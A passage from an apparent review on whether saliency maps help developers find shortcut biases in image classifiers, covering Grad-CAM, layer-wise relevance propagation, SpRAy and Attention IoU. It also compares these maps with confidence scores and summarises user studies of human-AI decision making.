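Much of the case for saliency maps rests on reports in which developers of a real model looked at the maps and discovered a fault. Unlike researchers who plant a bias, these developers don't know beforehand what they should find. How strongly such a report supports using saliency maps depends on what had already made the developers suspicious, what the maps added, and how the developers confirmed the fault.

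### Doctors and nurses

The best-known case comes from the original Grad-CAM paper, in which Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses. They used the 250 most relevant pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but was only 82 per cent accurate at test time, which gave the researchers a reason to look for a fault.

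The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. Consistent with this, it had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers checked the training pictures and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

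The paper reports the 90 per cent for "a more balanced test set", so the two figures may come from different pictures. If they do, the eight-point gain could overstate or understate the benefit of rebalancing. The gender counts are stronger evidence that the training data were skewed.

A developer could also have found this fault without maps by sorting the errors by gender. The maps helped by giving a reason to check gender. They could not have shown on their own that the network used gender, because they might also highlight faces if it used age or facial expression.

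### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

In another case, a fault did not show in the test scores. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 edition of the PASCAL VOC photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of numbers and applies a linear formula to them. On horses, the two models had almost the same average precision, 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it.

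The researchers made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation to see how much each model relied on an object's surroundings. For one picture of a horse, the network's map highlighted the animal, while almost all the heat in the other model's map was in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The average of many horse maps had a hot spot in the same corner, so the pattern was not limited to that picture.

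Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, returned to the case and reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The tagged pictures came from the same online collection. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

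This is the strongest of the well-known cases. The two edits show that the tag affected the answer, and nobody seems to have noticed it in the years researchers used the dataset as a benchmark. The case was also favourable for a saliency map because the tag was small, usually in the same corner, and far from the horse. Someone who saw heat there could easily find the tag and would have little reason to think the heat belonged there.

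The same maps showed that the Fisher vector classifier identified boats mainly by the water below them. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Relying on water may matter little in uses where the boats are always afloat.

### COVID-19 on chest radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated whether the networks were using features unrelated to the disease in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive and negative radiographs came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections could help a network classify the images correctly.

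Saliency maps for the COVID-19 models sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of the disease would be. They also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which, and these differed in style between the positive and negative images. Other maps highlighted arrows and notes that appeared in only one of the image collections. The edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart also seemed to matter, although radiologists don't routinely use them to assess COVID-19.

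The markers and arrows are easy to interpret because they have no medical connection to the disease. The diaphragm and the heart are harder to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that the networks were picking up differences in how patients were positioned, but the maps can't confirm this. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, which reviews their work, the team also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

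Other developers have taken similar maps as reassurance. *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* (2021) presents Grad-CAM maps of four positive radiographs. It concludes that the model can be trusted to rely on the parts of the image that contain information about the disease, because the maps highlighted the lungs. Nobody has shown this model to be faulty, but the four maps are weak evidence that it was sound, because DeGrave and colleagues' maps also highlighted the lungs some of the time.

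A saliency map can highlight the lungs even when the network isn't detecting disease. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), researchers trained networks to identify which public dataset a chest radiograph came from. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted the lungs much more on cropped images than on some other versions of the images. The researchers suggest that the networks relied partly on pixel intensity and texture, which can differ between datasets anywhere in the image, including the lungs. A COVID-19 classifier that used the same differences could therefore produce a misleadingly reassuring map.

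### What published cases leave out

These cases prove that people can discover real faults with saliency maps, but they don't show how often this happens. Suppose 40 teams have models with a serious bias, and inspecting saliency maps leads ten of them to discover it. Those ten teams have something interesting to publish. The other 30 probably don't know about the bias in their models, and would have little to write about if they did. Someone who read the ten reports could not tell whether the maps had revealed a quarter of the biases or all of them.

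The people who reported these cases also had reasons to choose good examples. Selvaraju and colleagues were introducing Grad-CAM, and several of the researchers who found the copyright tag had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation. They knew their methods unusually well and could choose which examples to publish. The faults they found are still real, but other developers may have less success with the same methods.

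Case reports contain even less evidence about false alarms. A developer who suspects a harmless feature, edits it out and sees no change will usually move on without reporting it. In the experiments with planted tags, maps often highlighted the tag even when the network did not use it. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) found a related problem in using Grad-CAM maps of doctors and nurses to measure gender bias. One approach greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased model when the maps were imperfect.

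None of the cases had a no-map condition either. A team with the same model but no maps might have found the gender bias from the errors, or the COVID-19 markers by comparing the collections. Such a team seems less likely to have found the copyright tag, because the test scores were good and nobody had a reason to examine the corners of horse pictures.

### Sorting thousands of maps into groups

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and a developer may never open the few that reveal a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can look at a few examples from each group. It works as follows:

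1. The software makes a relevance map for every picture of one class, such as every picture of a horse.
2. It shrinks each map to the same small grid. The main analysis used 20 by 20 cells, each holding the total relevance of the pixels it covers.
3. It links each map to the maps most similar to it. With *n* maps, each one is linked to about log *n* others.
4. It calculates how many well-separated groups the links form, and assigns each map to a group.
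5. A person looks at the groups and decides what the model is using in each.

The fourth step uses a matrix *W*, in which an entry is 1 if two maps are linked and 0 if they are not. A second matrix, *D*, has the number of links of each map on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The software computes

$$L = D - W$$

and finds the eigenvalues of *L*, a set of numbers that describe how the links are arranged. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

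Suppose there are six maps, three with heat in the bottom left corner and three with heat in the centre, and each map is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues of *L* are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If one corner map is also linked to one central map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of *L*, which let them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

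SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images into four groups. The heat was on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other parts of a showjumping course in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. When the researchers grouped the photographs instead of the maps, the groups reflected the colours and layout of the scenes, and the tagged pictures did not stand out.

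Bach and colleagues had already found the tag by looking at individual maps, but the method also found something new in the deep network. That network needed square pictures, so the software padded other pictures by repeating the pixels at their edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed considerably.

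Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this fault. They know about it only because a second method found it. Published examples of experts overlooking a fault while using saliency maps are rare. The maps did highlight the sky around aeroplanes, but that is easier to dismiss than a highlighted copyright tag.

SpRAy leaves a person with fewer maps to look at, but they still have to recognise what the maps in a group have in common and judge whether the model should be using it. The software cannot determine that a rider is a more acceptable clue to a horse than a copyright tag. Other methods automate more of the search. For example, *ViG-Bias* (2024) uses Grad-CAM maps to direct existing bias-discovery software towards the regions that influenced the classifier.

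### Measuring overlap in pictures of faces

*Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises many maps by measuring overlap. It compares a classifier's Grad-CAM map for one attribute, such as blond hair, with either an outline of the relevant part of the picture or the map for another attribute, such as being male. If the maps for blond hair and "male" closely match, the classifier may be using gender to predict hair colour.

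They first rescale each map so that its values add up to one. For two rescaled maps *P* and *Q*, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i P_i Q_i}{\sum_i \big(\tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q_i)\big)^2}$$

where *i* runs over the cells of the map. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. If one map is [0.5, 0.5, 0, 0] and the other is [0, 0.5, 0.5, 0], they share half of their heat and the score is 0.67.

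Serianni and colleagues tested the measure on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained networks on versions in which between 50 and 100 per cent of the birds had a matching background. As this share rose, the average overlap between the map and the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42, while accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81 to 21 per cent. In relative terms, the overlap fell by 42 per cent and the accuracy by 74 per cent, although they describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional. The overlap follows the bias in this simple case, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the bias reduces accuracy.

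They then examined CelebA, a widely used dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. For each attribute, the table compares the overlap between the two maps with the absolute correlation between the classifier's predictions for that attribute and for "male".

| Attribute | Correlation with "male" | Overlap with the map for "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
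| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The lipstick result is persuasive because the maps should highlight the mouth, but they also highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, much as they did for gender predictions. The maps for eyeglasses had a high overlap with those for gender, even though eyeglasses and gender were only weakly correlated. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained new gender classifiers, some only on faces with glasses and others only on faces without them. When glasses covered the eyes, the classifiers mainly used the mouth to predict gender. The researchers conclude that the original classifiers used different features of the same region for the two tasks, so the high overlap was not a sign of bias.

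Without the additional training, a developer might have reported a gender bias in the detection of glasses. The score also has no obvious threshold for concern. Of all the attributes, black hair overlapped least with "male", and it still scored 0.63.

Serianni and colleagues varied how strongly wavy hair and blond hair were each correlated with gender in the training data. The overlap for wavy hair fell as the correlation weakened, as expected if the data were causing the bias, but the overlap for blond hair did not change. They suggest that some unlabelled feature links blond hair with gender, but they don't identify it. Alternatively, the overlap for blond hair may have little to do with gender bias.

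The software can calculate these scores for thousands of faces, but a person has to choose which attributes to compare, notice the odd results and design further experiments to explain them.

### Finding shortcuts in medical models

Medical images contain many features that can mislead a model but have no fixed location. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) searched for such features in models trained on four datasets, covering skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. Some features were already in the data, such as the plasters that often appeared beside harmless skin lesions and the rulers that often appeared beside malignant ones. The researchers added others, including a black circle like the view through a microscope, a timestamp, and extra brightness.

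They began with SpRAy. For a ResNet-50 network that recognised melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, it grouped the maps that highlighted the black circle, which was always in the same place. It did not group the maps of pictures with rulers, because the rulers varied in position and angle.

The researchers then grouped the pictures by how much each internal channel of the network had contributed to the answer, regardless of where in the picture the channel's pattern occurred. This produced a group for rulers as well as one for the black circle. Grouping the channels themselves revealed some that responded to rulers and others to a bluish tint. These steps went well beyond looking at heatmaps.

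No single method worked for every feature. The extra brightness in chest radiographs was hard to recognise when the researchers grouped channels, but easy to detect with SpRAy. The timestamp was such a common clue for its class that it did not always stand out as unusual. Pahde and colleagues report that they detected all the features they considered, but they knew about these features in advance and could try several methods until one worked. The result therefore doesn't show how many unknown biases a hospital would find, or how many harmless groups it would have to investigate.

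Once a person identifies a suspicious feature, software can help find more pictures that contain it. The researchers used pictures with and without the feature to calculate a direction in the network's internal activations, then ranked other pictures by how far their activations pointed in that direction. Among pictures that annotators had not marked as containing a ruler or a pacemaker, the highest-ranked ones did contain one. The person can correct these labels and repeat the calculation to get a more accurate direction each time.

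Pahde and colleagues want specialists to inspect the groups and decide which features the model should stop using, because an unusual group may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease. Even then, correcting the model can be difficult. After one of their corrections, the ResNet-50 network classified 87 per cent of ordinary skin images correctly, but only 60 per cent when the researchers added the black circle to images of every class.

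## Confidence and uncertainty scores compared with saliency maps

A person judging an answer from a saliency map has to look at the image and decide whether the highlighted regions make sense. Confidence scores don't need this interpretation, so software can sort thousands of answers by confidence, and a person who has time to check only some can start with the lowest-scoring ones.

### Calibration, ranking and the cost of checking

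Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. A person checks the 100 images with the lowest confidence and finds 45 errors. The remaining 900 images contain 55 errors, an error rate of 6.1 per cent. If the person had checked 100 images at random, they would have found about ten errors, and the rate among the rest would still be 10 per cent. The table divides these invented images into four groups.

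| Images, sorted by confidence | Average confidence | Right | Wrong | Error rate in this group and all those below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident 100 | 70% | 55 | 45 | 10.0% |
| Next 200 | 90% | 170 | 30 | 6.1% |
| Next 300 | 97% | 285 | 15 | 3.6% |
| Most confident 400 | 99% | 390 | 10 | 2.5% |

The last column gives four points on a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of answers that people accept without checking, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Accepting every answer gives 100 per cent coverage and 10 per cent risk, while accepting only the 400 most confident answers gives 40 per cent coverage and 2.5 per cent risk. The curve would be flat if the score were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

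For these four groups, the AUROC of the confidence score is 0.80. Unlike the risk-coverage curve, the AUROC does not measure the classifier's accuracy. A better classifier with only 20 errors could have a lower risk at every level of coverage but also a lower AUROC, because its errors might be harder to detect. Someone choosing between two systems therefore needs the curve, but the AUROC is enough to compare a score and a map for the same system.

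Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is poor in the first group. Its average confidence is 70 per cent, but only 55 per cent of its answers are right, a gap of 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average of such gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

$$0.1 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 3.7 \text{ points}$$

If the software halved every confidence score, the scores would be badly calibrated, but the images would stay in the same order, so the person would find the same 45 errors. Calibration matters more when someone reads one score with no others to compare it with.

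A score can also be calibrated for one way of grouping cases but not for another. For example, it may be right on average for all the patients in a hospital, but too high for children and too low for adults. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a chosen grouping. The finer the groups in which a score is calibrated, the closer it comes to the true probability for each case.

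### Scores for classifiers and older VQA systems

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) compared many scoring methods for image classifiers, including on images that differed from the training data. The simplest score, the largest softmax probability, did best overall.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead et al., 2022) tested VQA models that could decline to answer and found that even the best models made many errors with high confidence. These models were more than 70 per cent accurate. But when the softmax score decided which questions to answer, they could answer fewer than 8 per cent of the questions while keeping errors to 1 per cent of the answers they gave. A separate network trained to predict whether an answer was right at least doubled the share of questions they could answer.

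### Four scores for vision-language models

The first score is token probability. A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. The answer's score can be the product of these probabilities, so an answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so researchers often use an average instead, such as the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here. The score can also be misleadingly low when a model divides its probability between two words for the same thing, such as "sofa" and "couch".

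The second kind of score measures agreement between repeated answers. Vo and colleagues used one version, semantic entropy, as a baseline in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. It groups answers with the same meaning before measuring how much they vary. If seven answers out of ten are "sofa", two are "couch" and one is "bench", the entropy is 1.16 bits when every word counts separately and 0.47 bits when "sofa" and "couch" count as one answer.

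The third is stated confidence, which users get by asking the model how sure it is. They can do this even if the company that runs the model doesn't reveal token probabilities. However, the reply is itself generated text, so it may not match either the token probabilities or the model's accuracy.

The fourth is a trained probe, the kind of classifier that Mann and colleagues trained on internal activations.

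How well these scores work depends on the model and the questions. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, token probability was barely better than chance, while agreement and probes did much better. Mann and colleagues also compared token probability with probes on VQA v2 and on TextVQA, where the model must read text in the picture. The table shows the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

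| Model | VQA v2, probability | VQA v2, probe | TextVQA, probability | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

The probe performed better in three of the six comparisons, and token probability performed better in the other three. A developer therefore can't assume that a score that works well for one model will work for another.

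Mann and colleagues also trained the probes on four fifths of the questions in a benchmark and tested them on the rest, so the test questions were similar to the training questions, an advantage the probes might not have in use. LLaVA-Bench has only 90 questions, which leaves 18 for testing. For each of the three models, the paper reports the same AUROC to three decimal places on LLaVA-Bench and POPE, so the LLaVA-Bench results add little independent evidence.

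The strong results for agreement are puzzling, because POPE's questions need only a "yes" or "no". If a model replies with a single word, asking it ten times gives only a rough estimate of that word's probability, which the software could have read directly. Mann and colleagues also excluded unlikely words by having the software choose each word from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent.

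For the picture of three baseball players, the model gave "Four" a probability of 92 per cent, so "Four" would be the only answer in the set. A model that began its reply with the number would therefore give the same wrong answer all ten times. Mann and colleagues instead expect the replies to switch between "Three" and "Four". That could happen if the model reasoned before answering, because different reasoning can lead to different answers, and they do describe the replies as sampled reasoning paths. If this is the explanation, agreement between replies will help much less with models that answer immediately.

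### Confident errors and unfamiliar images

Any of these scores can miss a confident error. In the invented example, ten errors are among the 400 most confident answers, and someone who starts with the least confident images would check those 400 last. Checking whether repeated answers agree has the same weakness. In Mann and colleagues' tests, about one answer in 11 was wrong even when all ten replies agreed.

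Confidence scores can also mislead on unfamiliar images, because a softmax classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it was trained on. A network trained only on cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. One remedy is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with different random units switched off. If the answers vary, the network has probably not learned enough about images of this kind. But if every version responds to the same misleading feature, they will all give the same wrong answer.

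Vision-language models can also fail to detect that an image is too poor to use. Vo and colleagues describe two 2025 studies of this problem. Cheng and colleagues found that models rarely identified artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when asked to, and then made inaccurate diagnoses. Shin and colleagues found that models made overconfident mistakes about degraded charts.

### Whether people can see uncertainty in a map

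People would have less need for an uncertainty score if a saliency map showed them how uncertain the model was. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested this with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each of 659 people classified one digit after seeing the label that a real network had given it. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, three similar training digits or a written explanation. The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout to sort the digits by low or high uncertainty, but did not show people this information.

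People with explanations could hardly distinguish low-uncertainty cases from high-uncertainty ones. They thought the network was confident in 84.3 per cent of the low-uncertainty cases and 77.8 per cent of the high-uncertainty cases, which gives a *d′* of about 0.24 for detecting high uncertainty. These figures combine the three kinds of explanation, so they don't show how well people did with maps alone.

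The maps did change which labels people accepted, but in the wrong direction. Compared with no explanation, they reduced the odds of agreeing with a low-uncertainty label by about 70 per cent and multiplied the odds of agreeing with a high-uncertainty label by about five. If half of the people would have accepted a label without a map, 23 per cent would accept it with a map when its uncertainty was low, and 84 per cent when its uncertainty was high. Müller calls the effect paradoxical because it led people to contradict the AI in the wrong situations.

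Despite these large changes, maps did not significantly affect how often people classified the digit correctly. This may be because Cau and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong labels at each level of uncertainty, so a confident label was no more likely to be right than an uncertain one. Trusting uncertain labels therefore did not lower people's accuracy in this experiment, but it would in ordinary use if uncertain labels were wrong more often.

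The size of the effect is also doubtful. The researchers used different digits for each kind of explanation, and only eight digits for the maps, four of which had low uncertainty. A few unusual digits or odd-looking maps could account for some of the difference. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can't read uncertainty from explanations than that maps always reverse people's trust.

Showing people similar training digits did more harm than showing them saliency maps. When uncertainty was low, the similar digits made people more likely to agree with the network and less likely to classify the digit correctly, mainly because people accepted the network's wrong answers.

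### Showing people the score

Researchers can show people a confidence or uncertainty score instead of a saliency map, but several experiments tested scores in ways that made them unlikely to help. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bar charts contained almost no information about errors, and Nguyen and colleagues chose pictures for which the confidence score was uninformative. Alqaraawi and colleagues' class scores made no reliable difference, but people saw them only for the example pictures, not the one they had to judge. These results don't show that people would ignore an informative score for the picture they are judging.

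A better-calibrated score does not necessarily lead to better decisions, though. Nalisnick and colleagues summarise two studies of people who were shown an AI's confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed too high or too low. Cao and others, in a different study from *R3Sieve*, found that confidence scores helped people, but that calibrating the scores made no difference.

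Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, whose work inspired Nalisnick and colleagues, offer an explanation based on what the person knows and the model does not. Suppose a doctor uses a model that is right in 70 per cent of the cases it gives 70 per cent confidence. In half of these cases, the patient's history leads the doctor to favour the model's answer, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time. In the other half, the history suggests a different answer, and the model is right 50 per cent of the time. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too low for the first half and too high for the second. To be useful to this doctor, it would have to be calibrated separately for cases in which the doctor is more confident and cases in which the doctor is less confident.

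People may also see no reason to consult a score. In Cau and colleagues' experiment, 215 people felt confident about digits the researchers had classed as hard for people, and 92 of those people got the digit wrong.

### Deciding who should answer

Software can use the score without showing it to anyone, by combining the model's probabilities with a person's answer. Nalisnick and colleagues examined a formula for this that starts from a record of the person's past answers:

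$$P(y \mid h, x) = \frac{c_{y,h}\, f_y(x)}{\sum_{y'} c_{y',h}\, f_{y'}(x)}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the model's probability for class *y*, *h* is the person's answer, and $c_{y,h}$ is how often the person has given that answer when the true class was *y*. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the person answers "dog". This person has said "dog" for 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats. The combined probability of "dog" is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73 per cent.

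The formula assumes that, once the true class is known, the person's answer and the model's are unrelated. If both relied on the animal's floppy ears, the formula counts that evidence twice and gives too high a confidence.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the formula by making a classifier's confidence more or less extreme without changing its labels. One test used 28,997 answers that 145 people gave for ImageNet pictures. The best-calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best combined predictions, as one would expect if people and the classifier used much the same features.

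The second test used photographs of skin lesions and simulated experts. When the simulated expert knew only the patient's age and sex and where the lesion was on the body, the best-calibrated classifier did give the best results. When the expert was a copy of the classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the highest accuracy. In both tests the researchers combined the answers afterwards and nobody saw a confidence score, so the results show how the formula behaves but don't measure how people respond to such scores.

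A hospital could also use the score to send doubtful cases to a doctor. The software should hand over a case only if the doctor's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence. In the invented example, the classifier correctly labeled 55 of the 100 images it was least confident about. A person who labeled only 50 of them correctly would make five more errors.

To follow this rule, the software has to estimate the person's accuracy as well as the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can't always estimate the person's accuracy when the person has information the software lacks. Two identical-looking scans may come from patients with very different histories, and the doctor may be right about one and wrong about the other. A rule based only on the scan has to treat both patients the same way.

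### Ranking errors and finding their cause

Scores are better than saliency maps for choosing which answers to check. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests on chest radiographs from Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the positive calls removed more false positives than keeping the half with the best-placed maps. In an example from Mann and colleagues, PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar, although a red collar was clearly visible. Its attention formed one compact spot and was among the most concentrated 15 per cent in the dataset, but the probability of its answer was only 54.6 per cent, close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Someone looking for scattered attention would pass over this answer, even though sorting by confidence would have put it among the first to check.

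Adding a saliency map to a score has had mixed results. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, heatmaps helped people somewhat on ImageNet by one estimate, but one kind made them worse at judging dog breeds. In Sayres and colleagues' study, adding a heatmap did not make doctors better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. Software for detecting false positives on chest radiographs improved little or not at all when it used the position of the highlighted areas.

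Unlike confidence scores, saliency maps can suggest why errors occur. A list of low-confidence answers doesn't show what they have in common, and a biased model may be confident about the pictures that would reveal the bias. Heatmaps revealed the copyright tag that the classifier used to recognise horses. The classifier had done well on the standard test, and sorting its answers by confidence would probably not have led anyone to the tag.

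Several scores together can indicate a cause, if researchers decide in advance which causes to look for. Vo and colleagues did this for their questions about facts linked to pictures. They put each model through a series of checks:

1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, and repeated the question with three wrong names. The model passed if it answered "yes" to the correct name and "no" to the others.
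2. They made some pictures that it had recognised gradually worse, until it no longer recognised them. This gave them failures whose cause was a poor image.
3. If the model recognised what was in the picture, they checked whether it answered the original question correctly.
4. If it did not, they asked again and included the name in the question. A correct answer now meant that the model knew the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture.

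The researchers then trained a probe for each decision. The probabilities of the four kinds of failure add up to an ordinary failure score, and the separate values suggest what went wrong. When the researchers used the predicted cause to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or supplying outside facts, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Some of these remedies give the model information it lacked, so the gain doesn't measure how well the probes detect errors.

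The probes were weak at distinguishing facts a model did not know from facts it knew but failed to retrieve. They can also recognise only the causes researchers defined. A probe trained to detect blurred images and unknown species would have no category for a copyright tag. A person who saw a saliency map highlight the corner of a picture could find the tag without having thought to look for it.

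## What a review of 68 user studies adds

Most experiments with saliency maps use one or two tasks, a few kinds of map and a limited set of pictures, so their results may not apply to other tasks, maps or pictures. Müller's review compares 68 studies from 52 publications, found mainly through a literature search in February 2024. It includes only studies that measured how well people performed with maps from a real model, not those that only asked whether people liked or trusted the maps. Müller set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics. At least 62 per cent of the studies tested lay people, while only 9 per cent tested specialists in the subject of the images, such as doctors.

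### Why the percentages add up to more than 100

Müller counts 47 studies that compared maps with a baseline without explanations. Of these, 55.3 per cent reported a benefit, 70.2 per cent reported no effect and 29.8 per cent reported a negative effect. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because a study can report different outcomes for different conditions or measures. For example, Sayres and colleagues' study of eye disease falls into all three categories, because heatmaps helped doctors grade patients with the disease, made them worse at grading patients without it, and did not improve their accuracy overall.

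Müller also lists the outcomes of each study, which the table below combines. The table leaves out two studies by Sun and colleagues because the list matches Müller's totals only without them.

| Outcomes reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Only benefits | 9 |
| Benefits and no effect | 12 |
| Benefits and costs | 4 |
| Benefits, costs and no effect | 1 |
| Only no effect | 12 |
| Costs and no effect | 8 |
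| Only costs | 1 |

The 55.3 per cent is therefore the share of the 47 studies in which maps helped with at least one thing. Maps didn't help at all in the other 21, and they helped without any null result or cost in only nine.

Some of the benefits also come from weak comparisons. According to Müller, only 38 of the 68 studies had a condition without explanations, so at least nine of the 47 did not. These include four studies from *HIVE*, which compared people's performance with random guessing. All four count as benefits, as do the test of Taylor-CAM, which had no group without maps, and a study by Lu and colleagues, which compared regions chosen by explanation methods with randomly chosen ones. Without these six studies, the share with a benefit falls from 26 of 47 to 20 of 41, or 49 per cent.

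The counts also don't measure the size of an effect. Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment is one of the nine with only benefits, although maps led to less than one extra correct prediction per person. Park and colleagues' is another, although its participants never saw a map without text. Some of the experiments with null results were too small to detect a modest benefit. Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, including those that only stated whether a difference was significant.

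### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Müller's main finding is that the effect of a map depends on the task and the model's accuracy. Maps help people judge the model, for instance by predicting its output, mostly when the model is wrong, but they help people classify images mostly when the model is right.

This makes sense given what people need in each task. When they judge the model, an odd map can weaken belief projection. When they classify an image, a map can point to the relevant details. Müller compares this use of maps with older visual inspection research, in which a computer marked suspicious places in an image. Correct marks helped people find targets, while wrong marks led them to miss real targets and report ones that weren't there.

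Saliency maps could produce both parts of the pattern without improving sensitivity, by making people more suspicious when they judge the model and more trusting when they classify the image. Müller does not calculate sensitivity, so the review can't rule this out.

The evidence for each half is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. Folke, Yang and Shafto co-wrote three of the five publications that most clearly support the first half. For the second half, Müller cites Sayres and colleagues and four publications in which people learned to tell similar categories apart. In two of those four, people predicted a model's output, which Müller classifies elsewhere as a task about the model. In the other two, by Mac Aodha and colleagues and by Wang and Vasconcelos, people saw maps as feedback while learning to recognise things such as butterflies or birds, and did better later, when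 the maps were no longer shown. This is good evidence that maps can help people learn, but Müller does not describe any comparison with maps for wrong answers. Sayres and colleagues' study is therefore the main direct evidence for the second half.

The two kinds of task are also hard to separate. Müller acknowledges having classified two tasks with the same structure differently. In one, people decided whether part of an image matched a word, and in the other they accepted or rejected a model's prediction. Similarly, people judged whether a model's prediction was correct in both Nguyen and colleagues' experiment and the agreement task in *HIVE*, but Müller classifies the first as a task about the image and the second as one about the model. Reclassifying a few such studies could change the pattern.

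### The tasks that maps suit best

Müller found the most consistent benefits in studies of bias detection. Of the nine such studies with a recorded effect, the review lists eight as showing a benefit. The exception is the experiment with captions on pictures of taxis and cucumbers.

Few of these nine studies were controlled comparisons with a group that saw no maps. Two that were, one by Colin and colleagues and one by Fel and colleagues, used the same kind of prediction task and shared several researchers. Ribeiro and colleagues questioned the same students before and after they saw the maps. Three others, by Balayn, Sun and their colleagues, studied how developers work with maps, partly through interviews. The developers said maps helped them form and test ideas about which features a model used. But Balayn and colleagues also found that developers could settle on an apparent fault after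 a few examples and stop looking for other faults.

False alarms are a further concern. Müller reports that in an experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, maps helped people recognise when a model relied on an artefact in the data, but were less helpful for recognising when it did not. Grad-CAM helped, while people using Integrated Gradients did no better than chance.

At the other extreme, four studies examined why a model misclassifies pictures, which often happens because two classes look alike. None found that saliency maps helped, and three found that they hurt performance.

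For ordinary classification, Müller found no convincing evidence that saliency maps help, whether the images were easy or hard. In a study by Chu and colleagues, people estimated age from photos of faces no better with maps than without. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles. Specialists did not usually benefit either. In a study by Richard and colleagues, experts looking for mines in sonar images took longer with maps and were no more accurate.

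### Two readings of the same ratings

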